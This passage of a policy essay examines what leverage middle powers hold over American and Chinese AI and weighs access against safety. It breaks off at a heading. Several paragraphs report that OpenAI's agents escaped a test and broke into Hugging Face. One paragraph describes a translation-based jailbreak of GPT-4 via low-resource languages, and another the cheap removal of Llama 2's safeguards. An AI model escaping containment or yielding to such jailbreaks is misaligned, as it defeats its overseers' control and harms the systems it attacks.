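The Netherlands has the strongest single asset. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the world's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. It also accounts for 90 per cent of shipments of the older immersion machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) from AEI, an American think tank. AEI sees these machines as an ideal point for the United States to restrict China's computing power. Part of Washington's policy community therefore already treats the Dutch monopoly as a tool of American policy.

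Dylan studied ASML because it should be the easiest case for a middle power. The United States wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling advanced immersion machines to China. The two governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Netherlands imposed controls in June. At first the Dutch seemed to have gained a lot of time. ASML could keep shipping under licence until January 2024, and China's share of its immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023.

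But the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences soon after American officials discovered how many machines were going to China. In October 2023 the United States extended its jurisdiction to less advanced ASML machines with any American content. The Dutch aligned their rules with the American ones in September 2024.

The United States could have applied a tougher rule at any time, covering foreign products made with American technology. None of the former American officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for delaying it. They held back mainly because the Biden administration wanted to protect its alliances. A Dutch threat to stop deliveries would have had little credibility. The Netherlands could have hurt the United States only by ruining ASML, which gets its EUV light source from San Diego and makes its EUV machines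 under an American licence.

This evidence comes from officials' memories of a single dispute, which was about sales to China, not Dutch access to AI. ASML produces only about 70 EUV machines a year, so its bargaining position could improve as demand for chips grows. But the goodwill that protected the Dutch came from one administration.

Other countries control parts of the same supply chain. The German company Zeiss has a monopoly on the mirrors in EUV machines, and Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals for advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI processors, although the American company Micron competes with them. Together, these countries could stop the production of frontier chips, but they would lose some of their own largest exports.

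Forethought, a research group, discusses a bargain in which middle powers keep supplying chips and the United States guarantees them access to frontier AI. This guarantee is hard to make credible, because the United States might break it once its AI was powerful enough to do without them. Forethought's proposed remedy is for middle powers to demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if access ended. No American government is likely to accept this soon, and Forethought itself places the idea at a much later stage.

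### Minerals, electricity and sites

Developing countries are better placed in minerals. Indonesia mines about 60 per cent of the world's nickel, and the Democratic Republic of Congo about 70 per cent of its cobalt. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 to make foreign companies build smelters there, but Chinese companies own most of the country's smelters, which leaves it dependent on them. Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 to raise the price, and lost income during months without normal sales. Neither metal gives its producers much control over AI, since most of the supply goes into steel and batteries.

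A mineral can also be worth more in a trade negotiation than in one about AI. In July 2025 Indonesia agreed to lift restrictions on critical mineral exports to the United States, and Washington reduced a threatened tariff from 32 to 19 per cent. The lower tariff protected Indonesian jobs immediately, which access to a frontier model would not have done.

For chips and electronics, gallium and rare earths matter more, and China refines most of both. China has also used minerals as leverage more effectively than any other country. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, and within weeks the United States suspended a new rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China could do this because it can withstand American tariffs for some time, which few middle powers can do.

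Middle powers may do better by offering supplies than by withholding them. When Norway became the 15th signatory of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, a US official stressed that the country has both mineral reserves and the world's largest sovereign wealth fund, according to GovConExec. The fund can be used sooner, because a mine can take more than ten years to open. But Norway runs the fund as a financial investor, and using it to put pressure on American companies would endanger Norwegians' own savings.

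Electricity and land have become more valuable as data centres have grown. The United Arab Emirates plans a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The country was the first international partner in the American Stargate data-centre project, and Chatham House presents it as having aligned itself with Washington from a position of strength. It got access to advanced chips, but the chips need American export licences, and it agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as its own.

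A country that hosts data centres has the most influence before they are built, when it can ask for a share of the computing time or for priority access in an emergency. Later it could cut the power, but the company could move much of the work elsewhere, and other investors would become warier of the country. Data centres also leave less electricity for homes and other industries. In Ireland, they used 22 per cent of metered electricity in 2024.

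### Markets, expertise and votes

The European Union, with about 450 million people, has the clearest record of changing what AI companies do. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for complying with the Act, including by assessing severe risks. Meta refused to sign, and in 2024 it had withheld a model from Europe because of regulatory uncertainty. A large market can therefore get companies to change, but its residents may get products late or not at all.

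Canada's experience was worse. It planned to collect a 3 per cent tax on the digital revenues of large companies, most of them American. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and Canada withdrew it two days later. Three-quarters of Canadian exports went to the United States, so Canada did not meet Dylan's third condition. India has far more AI users than Canada but has hardly tried to use them as leverage, preferring investment and voluntary rules.

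AI talent is potentially a major asset for middle powers, but some of it is abroad. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. This includes people such as a Canadian or Indian who has spent twenty years in California, so the figure overstates how many researchers these countries have now. Attracting them back would take high salaries and plenty of compute. Most of the data developers use for training is already public. Hospitals and industrial companies hold more valuable records, but a government that traded them for access to AI would have to justify this to the patients and firms concerned.

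Britain has turned expertise into influence more successfully. Its AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told Reuters that other governments then wanted to learn from the institute. Developers benefit from a credible outside test, and Britain learns about dangerous abilities early. But the institute depends on the companies' cooperation, and it might lose access if it published too much or too harshly.

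Votes are the easiest bargaining tool to use. The G77 has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the General Assembly, and the Assembly appointed the UN's scientific panel over American opposition. A vote can create a body or deny legitimacy to a rule, but it can't make a company open its laboratory. The limits of voting were also clear after December 2017, when the Assembly voted 128 to nine to condemn American recognition of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, despite American threats to cut aid to countries that did so. The United States still moved its embassy to Jerusalem five months later.

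### Four possible futures

How much any of these assets is worth depends partly on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and colleagues use two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best models and open or cheap ones. Together these give four scenarios:

- "Chokepoint World" combines fast progress with a large gap. The United States has both the means and the motive to restrict its best models, and other countries need some hold over it.
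- "Transform or Die" has fast progress but a small gap. Most countries can get powerful AI, and the danger is reorganising too slowly to benefit from it.
- "Tiered Access" has slower progress and a large gap, so a country's relations with the supplier largely determine which models it gets.
- "Adopt for Advantage" has slower progress and a small gap. Countries can use cheap models and compete on how well they apply them.

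The Carnegie article notes that the restrictions of June 2026 fit the first scenario. The evidence on how far open models trail closed ones is mixed. Abecassis and colleagues put the gap at more than six months in one passage and at only three months, for certain abilities, in another. A lag of a few months hardly matters to a ministry that wants to translate documents, but it could matter a great deal to one defending a power grid against a new kind of cyber attack.

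Winter-Levy and colleagues conclude that a position in the supply chain is useful in almost every scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Dylan's finding that even ASML gave the Dutch little influence. The two are compatible if a country treats such a position mainly as a source of income and a reason for others to stay on good terms, and does not expect to win a confrontation by using it. Winter-Levy and colleagues also advise governments to keep their options open, since those that wait for certainty may find it too late to act.

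### Buying together or building together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them can preserve some freedom of choice. One way is to buy together. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, recommends shared public procurement, standards and verification. If Canada, Britain and several others ordered AI for their hospitals under the same safety conditions, a developer that refused those conditions would lose a large contract. Each government would have to accept that some of the money would go to its partners' companies.

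In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026), Liu considers national self-sufficiency unattainable and prefers small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) also favours cooperation on cyber security, citing earlier crises in which middle powers did better by working together.

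Britain has been trying to organise such a group. Kendall announced in April 2026 that Britain would work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada, and said this would not weaken its relationship with the United States. In *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, British Progress urges the government to go further and concentrate on leverage, because Washington can withdraw access "at a few hours' notice". But Britain's testing institute needs American models, so Britain can coordinate other countries' views on safety more easily than it can lead them in a dispute with its main supplier.

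Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI skills and resources, jointly build a frontier model, following the examples of the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. The economic argument is sound because the cost of training a model does not rise with the number of people who later use it, so ten countries can split the cost of a single model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $20.6 billion. The EU has already committed more than €20 billion to large computing centres.

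Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, gives a much higher estimate. In an interview summarised by Reed, he estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build a lasting competitor to OpenAI, including research, staff and successive models. The Oxford plan covers only one training run and one cluster, so Leicht's figure is the better guide for a government that wants to remain at the frontier.

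Even then, the partners would train their model mostly on American-designed chips, so Washington could delay the project by refusing export licences. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht accepts that some readers will see the proposal as a plan and others as proof that it could never work. The closest official step so far came in March 2026, when Canada and Norway agreed only to explore cooperation on compute and on frontier models designed for safety (Norwegian government, 2026).

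### Whose coalition?

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), published in The Straits Times, *Financial Times* columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already "dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Tewari (2026) makes a related argument from India in *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*. The older liberal order gave middle powers some part in setting norms in exchange for military and diplomatic support. Tewari argues that they still depend on the great powers but cannot shape the order they criticise.

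This objection is strong against any strategy that requires confronting the United States. Most of the countries that could build a joint model are American allies, and they would have to risk their defence to obtain better terms on AI. The objection is weaker against shared testing or procurement, which Washington has less reason to punish. American companies also depend on foreign customers to help pay for their data centres, and the June restrictions would have cost them much of that revenue if they had lasted.

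Another problem is that neither coalition includes Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa. The Oxford researchers who want an international consortium name Canada, France, Japan and South Korea as partners for Britain, and Leicht's group consists of allied democracies. Yet Dória and de Carvalho say the three omitted countries have strategic resources and set the G20's agenda during their consecutive presidencies. If richer governments ask these countries to join without finding out what they want, Dória and de Carvalho expect "partnerships of misrecognition", in which the partners use the same words but expect different things.

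In Ottawa, "sovereignty" usually means not depending on an American company, while an African government may gain more sovereignty from having several foreign suppliers to choose from. Jane Munga of the Carnegie Endowment writes that for African developers, choosing a model is a practical matter of affordability, access and agency. A joint frontier project would interest them only if it offered cheap access. In return, African countries could contribute minerals, customers and votes, which a group of rich democracies lacks. A coalition that included them would have more to bargain with, but its members would find it harder to agree on what to ask for.

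### Who signed what

Signatures show which coalitions governments have chosen. The table compares the signatories of WAICO's treaty, the two texts on severe risk (the Call and the Paris Declaration), and the New Delhi declaration on access. It uses the 24 WAICO founders whose names are public and the 20 countries that signed the Call at its launch. The overlap counts with New Delhi are minimums.

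| Pair of texts | Countries in both | Examples of countries in only one |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO and the Call | Kazakhstan | Brazil and Indonesia (WAICO); Kenya and Singapore (the Call) |
| WAICO and Paris | None | Russia (WAICO); Canada (Paris) |
| WAICO and New Delhi | China, Cuba, Iran, Russia | Pakistan (WAICO); United States (New Delhi) |
| The Call and Paris | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | South Africa (the Call); France (Paris) |
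| The Call and New Delhi | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Netherlands, Spain | South Africa and Türkiye (the Call); China (New Delhi) |
| Paris and New Delhi | Finland, France, Netherlands | United States and China (New Delhi) |

The numbers in the first row alone don't prove that governments had to choose between China's organisation and the Norwegian-Finnish appeal. A random selection of 20 of the 193 UN members would probably include two or three of the 24 named founders, and the actual number is one. Some of the 14 unnamed founders might also have signed the Call. Who was approached matters too, because Norway began by contacting other governments itself.

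Kazakhstan is the clearest case of hedging, which means joining rival groups to avoid depending on either. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, WAICO in July and the Call in September. In Washington, it also signed the AI Opportunity Partnership, which promotes "pro-innovation regulation", according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*. The country borders both Russia and China and mines about 40 per cent of the world's uranium, so it has reason to want more than one customer and protector. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes such countries as swing states and links their position to strategic ambiguity. Kazakhstan can easily maintain this ambiguity as long as nobody asks it to vote on a threshold that China rejects or to exclude a Chinese supplier.

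The overlapping endorsements of the New Delhi declaration are more consistent with indifference. The United States, China, Russia and Ukraine could all endorse it because it required almost nothing of them, so their signatures reveal little about them. Refusals are more informative. The United States made a real choice when it endorsed the declaration but not the Call, since President Trump openly rejects international control of AI. South Africa and Türkiye endorsed the Call but not the declaration, which is harder to interpret because neither has explained its choice.

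Norway and Finland belong to the American supply-chain group while leading the Call, an appeal for controls that Washington opposes. This looks more like disagreement within one camp than hedging between two. Australia, Singapore and the Emirates have also joined the group and backed the Call. These countries have faced few consequences so far, because the Call does not restrict trade with anyone. Their ability to keep both commitments will be tested when one of these texts requires them to spend money, pass a law or exclude a supplier. WAICO's treaty is the first to require a legal step, and only China and Russia are known to have completed it.

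### The US-Chinese dialogue

Bremmer (2026), the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, warns that if middle powers don't act, the United States and China will lock in bilateral deals on infrastructure, digital systems and security across the developing world. The two countries have also begun to deal with each other directly. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In Shenzhen in November, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Rachman called the Shenzhen summit "simultaneously inconsequential and chilling".

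States outside the channel still have reason to welcome it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. If American agents broke into a Chinese bank in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent retaliation that would also harm countries outside the dispute.

But a bilateral channel gives those countries no right to a warning. If the same agents were inside a Kenyan payment system, Kenya would depend on one of the two governments choosing to inform it. American allies may hear through their intelligence links, and the signatories of the Paris Declaration, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to share early signs of harm. Most developing countries have neither. Governments faced a similar problem in 1986, when the Soviet Union kept silent about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish workers detected the radiation.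 Five months later, they adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any others that its nuclear accident may affect. No similar convention exists for AI, although several speakers asked the Security Council for a common reporting system in the same month that the United States announced its channel with China.

The US-China dialogue could also settle questions that other states want to discuss. If American and Chinese officials agree on what counts as an incident, companies will probably build their reporting around that definition, and a later UN text would have to follow it or compete with it. Vashistha (2026) argues in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world already has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

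Other states can change a deal that two great powers have drafted. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Mexico and other states without nuclear weapons then obtained stronger provisions on peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament talks, because the treaty would have achieved little without their signatures. Washington and Beijing can run an incident channel by themselves, but other states will have comparable influence if the two later want them to adopt the same guardrails, for example to keep dangerous models out of third countries' data centres.

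## Inclusive development and safety compared

A government has to decide what it wants from American and Chinese guardrails before it can bargain over them. Supporters of wider access and supporters of protection from severe harm both have serious arguments. They disagree about open models, export controls, budgets and the pace of frontier development, but they want many of the same institutions.

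### The case for access first

Advocates of inclusive development start from what people lack now. Malawi has fewer than one doctor for every 10,000 people, so a nurse with a reliable AI assistant might catch an illness that nobody else would diagnose. Keeping the assistant out of the clinic as a precaution could also lead to deaths, which would not appear in incident reports.

Some evidence supports such benefits. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics, studied nearly 40,000 patient visits in Nairobi. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with an AI assistant made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors than those without. The result is promising but not conclusive, because patients did not report significantly better recovery and OpenAI had an interest in the outcome.

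The fear is that a few foreign companies will decide who gets such tools and on what terms. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an estimate by the think tank RAND that American chatbots received about 93 per cent of visits to the main language-model sites in August 2025, and Chinese ones about 6 per cent. The South Centre warned in Geneva that developing countries could become dependent on systems trained on their own national data. It wants money and training, and it also wants countries to treat this data as a sovereign resource so that they can control its use and share in the income.

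Some advocates distrust the safety agenda itself. The Global South Alliance, a network of civil-society groups, asked the UN Dialogue to move beyond the narrow "AI safety" of past summits and deal with existing harms, such as the exploitation of people who label training data. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes a harsher version of this criticism, arguing that institutions in rich countries define safety by what frontier models might do, and that their controls amount to "enforced technological underdevelopment" elsewhere. Meanwhile, simpler surveillance systems reach African, Asian and Latin American police forces with little scrutiny.

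A government that demands access to AI for its people may also use it to watch them, which is a weakness in the case for access. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and found credible evidence in 35 that the government had used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks to rights.

### The case for safety first

Safety advocates start from harms that nobody can reverse and no country can opt out of. A state can postpone buying AI, but it cannot keep out a pathogen that someone abroad designed with AI's help, or an agent that spreads through the internet. Their best evidence is recent. The UN's Scientific Panel found that safeguards were falling behind, and a few weeks later OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. If a failure could be irreversible and nobody can yet estimate its probability well, testing before release is a small burden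 compared with the possible harm.

This argument also gives poorer states a claim to take part. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), perhaps the strongest reason to involve more countries is that AI rules will work only if they are global, since bad actors can move elsewhere or hide their location.

Safety advocates rarely oppose wider access, but they think its supporters assume too much about the AI systems being shared. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) call the trade-off between innovation and safety "largely artificial". They argue that badly governed systems will enrich those who are already well placed and leave the burdens to those least able to bear them. They also warn that contracts, data centres and standards are hard to change once a country has adopted them.

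Safety is also a concern in the Global South. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers and practitioners from Africa, proposes an African AI safety institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Its definition of safety includes existential risk as well as election manipulation, lost jobs and dependence on foreign cloud companies.

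The safety agenda's main weakness is that its benefits are hard to measure. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that risk management still suffers from "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps". Nobody can say how much a given test reduces the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a finance minister can estimate the effect of laying more fibre-optic cable.

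### The structural critique

Two civil-society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, reject the terms of this debate. The Forum has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26 (CADE, 2026). Before the Geneva Dialogue in July 2026, they argued in a joint statement, published in full by the African digital-rights group CIPESA (2026), that AI has "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They say a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of AI data-centre capacity, while communities in the South supply cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water.

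They asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- Developers should follow the precautionary principle and a worldwide minimum standard for decent work, to end what the coalitions call "AI extractivism".
- States should apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which all countries share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. In AI, this would mean paying for locally led infrastructure and models in the South.
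- Governments should halt the sale and use of high-risk systems, including remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. They should also adopt a binding UN treaty on multinational companies.
- Rules on cross-border data should respect each country's development needs and let communities decide how others use data about them.
- The world should have public computing power, through a "CERN for AI" that connects research centres and is open to innovators from developing countries.

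The Global Digital Justice Forum's written submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), asks for much more than the G77, which mainly seeks voluntary finance and technology transfer. It is also stricter on safety than the Paris Declaration. The Forum cites the International AI Safety Report, says that voluntary commitments have failed, and wants an independent body to enforce risk assessments before companies deploy high-risk systems. It complains that a "pro-industry approach" dominates debates on safety. It objects more to who runs safety policy, and for whose benefit, than to safety as an aim.

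The critique explains why a country can gain access to AI and still have little power over it, which the other two positions tend to neglect. Its remedies are less convincing. Many governments in the South want the surveillance systems that the coalitions would halt, so giving the state more control over data may not give communities any control. States are still negotiating the treaty on multinational companies, which they began in 2014. A public computing network would have to buy its chips from the companies whose dominance it was meant to reduce, and it would need more of the energy and minerals whose extraction the coalitions condemn.

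Their concern about concentration has support in Europe. In its *CFG submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, asks the Dialogue to treat control of computing power as a matter for governance rather than leave it to the market. The think tank points out that rules on how people use AI cannot govern the decisions of the few companies that make the chips.

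### Open models: access against misuse

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can adapt the model and no foreign government can switch it off. For a poor country, this may be the best available option. The two coalitions caution that people often run open models on infrastructure that a large company owns.

The danger of publishing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them, and removing the safeguards is cheap. In 2023 Palisade Research, an American safety group, stripped most of the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Supporters of openness reply that closed models have not been safe either. OpenAI does not publish the weights of its leading models, yet its agents attacked Hugging Face.

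Technical work may reduce the conflict. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute left text on dangerous biology out of a small model's training data. The model resisted thousands of steps of retraining on such material and lost little general ability. It could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so the method protects less well against attackers who already have that information.

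Access should take priority for most models, since a modest translation model, for example, adds little danger. The case for testing before publication is much stronger for frontier models, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published it. If open models trail closed ones by only a few months, a short delay for tests would do little harm to a poor country, provided the developer did eventually publish.

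### Export controls and restricted release

Chips are a tempting point of control because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Export limits might slow a rival's military programme or a reckless developer. Similarly, a company can give a new model to selected users first, so they can fix weaknesses in their software before criminals get the same tool.

The objection is that someone has to choose who gets access, and poorer countries are rarely among the first chosen. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that left 18 close partners largely free to buy advanced chips and capped sales to about 120 other countries. The cap covered Kenya, India and Brazil but also Switzerland and Poland, so the categories followed Washington's trust in a country more closely than the country's income. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies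 had to comply.

*The LLM Mirage* extends the objection to compute thresholds, which impose extra duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing power in training. It argues that these thresholds keep local innovators out and make them dependent on Northern services. This argument is less persuasive than the complaint about chips. The EU's threshold for extra safety duties is 10²⁵ operations, which costs millions of dollars to reach, so few start-ups in Accra or Dhaka would come near it. A much lower threshold could do the damage the paper describes.

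Evidence on whether chip controls improve safety is thin. The controls probably help explain why China has so much less computing power than the United States, but they do not make the models that Chinese companies still release any safer.

Restricted release has a clearer safety benefit and a clearer drawback. If banks in London can repair their software with a new model and banks in Nairobi cannot, attackers have a reason to turn to Nairobi. Developers could reduce this risk by including cyber-response teams from every region among the first users. The Call states that oversight must not widen the gap in access, and including these teams would be a practical way to honour that.

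### Scarce money and diplomatic time

A ministry with three digital specialists cannot send them to every meeting, and 2.2 billion people are still offline. Iluobe and Selvan describe the argument that AI safety is "something of a luxury good", which governments can take up once they have met basic needs. They reply that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already affecting Africa, and that large technology firms influence what governments treat as urgent. Their reply is convincing for those harms but less convincing for loss of control over a frontier model, which Zambia's government can do little about alone.

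National spending shows no sign that safety has been crowding out skills. Adams and colleagues found some activity on AI literacy in 106 of their 135 countries, but only 28 had built independent bodies to oversee AI. In Africa, Segun and colleagues found concrete activity on safety, accuracy or reliability in 26.8 per cent of the states they measured.

Testing also costs less than computing power. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-funded body of its kind, has had a budget of about £66 million a year, compared with the $3 billion António Guterres wants for a Global Fund. An African institute could be much smaller, and many countries could share it. Diplomatic time is harder to share, and participants at a February 2026 meeting of diplomats and experts agreed that the UN Dialogue needed a selective agenda, according to the *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026). They also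 said that trust helps people adopt AI, which is a reason to discuss testing and access in the same session.

### Whether to slow the frontier

Those who want to slow frontier development argue that researchers need time to make safeguards work, and that poor countries would lose little in the meantime. Most of the gains from AI in clinics, schools and farms depend on spreading existing models. For example, a pause in training more powerful systems would not have removed the assistant in the Nairobi study, which ran on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

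Many leaders of developing countries fear delay more than AI itself. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI," a remark Iluobe and Selvan quote at the start of their study. A pause could also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began, so at the UN Pakistan supported slowing down but warned against gatekeeping.

The better economic argument against a pause is that frontier capabilities soon become cheap. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 had fallen about 280-fold in under two years. If slower frontier research also slowed this decline, poorer users would be affected most. However, much of the fall came from competition and better engineering, which could continue while companies held back from training more dangerous systems.

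No one has measured how a slowdown would affect poor countries, and much would depend on its design. Limiting the most capable systems while widening access to existing ones would meet much of Pakistan's concern. President Donald Trump rejects even such a limit. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said of AI at the General Assembly, as reported in China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

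### Where the two agendas meet

Testing AI models in local languages serves both inclusive development and safety, because anyone with a translator can exploit a gap in one language. In 2023 researchers at Brown University used an online translator to put harmful English requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages with little training data. By trying several of these languages, they got usable harmful answers from GPT-4 for 79 per cent of the requests, compared with under 1 per cent in English. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the method required no knowledge of Zulu. Governments have been slow to respond. Adams and colleagues found policies on cultural and linguistic diversity in 47 countries, few of which require developers to use diverse data or adapt their systems.

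Incident reporting also needs wider coverage. Reports to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, rose 46 per cent in 2025, according to Adams and colleagues. They add that many harms go unreported because people cannot reach a reporting system or do not know that AI was involved. Countries would need to both send and receive warnings. Segun and colleagues found no AI safety institute in Africa, but the continent's existing computer incident response teams could handle these warnings.

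Costa Rica has good reason to care about attacks on weak infrastructure. In 2022 criminals attacked its finance ministry and then its public health service with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The president declared a national emergency, and hospitals went back to paper. AI agents could let attackers strike many such targets at once. A development programme that puts hospital records online without securing them would create more targets, so the same budget should cover both digitisation and security.

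Public institutions also have to be able to test the AI systems they buy. President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that countries "must build the capacity to audit these models" rather than depend on a few private actors. The South Centre wants much the same for developing countries, and the Global South Alliance's *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) suggest dedicated funding for regional audits that evaluators can adapt to local conditions. Testing a few national flagship projects would not be enough. In a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues, Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme observes that AI mostly enters government through many small purchases and software updates, often outside any formal AI policy.

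Some prominent scientists and former leaders already combine the two agendas. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* calls for a broader idea of AI safety that includes social, political and economic effects. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Maria Ressa and Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo. The broader definition may bring in more countries, but it could also let a government claim progress on safety through a literacy campaign while nobody tests whether AI systems can help people make biological weapons.

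### Do rich countries want safety and poor ones development?

Government texts partly support this common claim. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union from 2023 to 2026, along with 13 national AI strategies and the Union's own. They coded each text by hand for tone and for emphasis on development and safety. All the strategies strongly emphasised development. They rated the emphasis on safety as high in the strategies of Nigeria and Morocco, low in six others and intermediate in the remaining five. Where governments discussed risk, they focused on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs, and wrote little about frontier systems.

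The sample is small and leaves out some texts because of their language. It also includes no rich countries, so it cannot show that African governments care less about safety than European ones do. Some of the coding is debatable. Iluobe and Selvan find little attention to concentration of power, yet Kenya's strategy names "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as problems.

UN speeches do not fit the claim well. AI came up in two General Debate speeches in 2017 and about 39 in 2023, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that count does not sort countries by income. *UNGA General Debate speeches on AI*, a compilation of the 2023 passages, describes Israel and the United Kingdom as advocating serious action and Malta as completely dismissive, though all three are high-income countries. In September 2026, Brazil's president, Luiz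 Inácio Lula da Silva, condemned "a race with no ethical boundaries", while South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, focused on the unequal distribution of benefits.

Richer and poorer countries do differ in how often their policies are legally binding. Adams and colleagues found that where a country had a policy on a subject they reviewed, it was binding in 58 per cent of cases in the Global North and 22 per cent in the South. Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, argues in another foreword to the index that the South lacks bargaining power more than legal skill, because its governments must regulate technologies they depend on and cannot replace. The EU's AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections added since the index's previous edition, so much of the North's lead comes from Europe.

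The best evidence on what citizens prefer comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, relied on government or companies, and applied nationally or internationally, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices. Overall, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation.

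| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
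| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |

The preference for safety was weaker in the developing countries, but it did not reverse in any of them. The experiment tested attitudes to "innovation" rather than to access to AI, so it did not offer the choice that divides diplomats. It also covered only seven countries, none of them among the poorest, which cannot represent the whole world.

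Polls on how people feel about AI show a wider gap. GZERO Media (2026) reported on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on society, and Nigerians the most optimistic, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. The Star's *Study* (2025) describes a UN Development Programme survey of 21 countries in which more than six in ten people in developing nations trusted AI systems to serve society's interests.

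People can be optimistic about AI and still worry about its risks. In a 25-country survey by the Pew Research Center, Brazilians were among the most concerned, along with Americans, Italians and Australians, Futurism reported. Only 14 per cent of Indians and 12 per cent of Kenyans had heard a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France, so opinions in India and Kenya may still change considerably. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that hope and anxiety were rising together. Across the countries surveyed, 59 per cent of people saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while 52 per cent said such products made them nervous.

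The claim therefore describes what governments emphasise and how hopeful their citizens feel, but not what people choose when they must weigh safety against innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, higher education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. This may help explain the difference, since most officials belong to this group and governments were the only participants to put capacity-building first in the UN's consultations.

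### A health ministry buys an AI system

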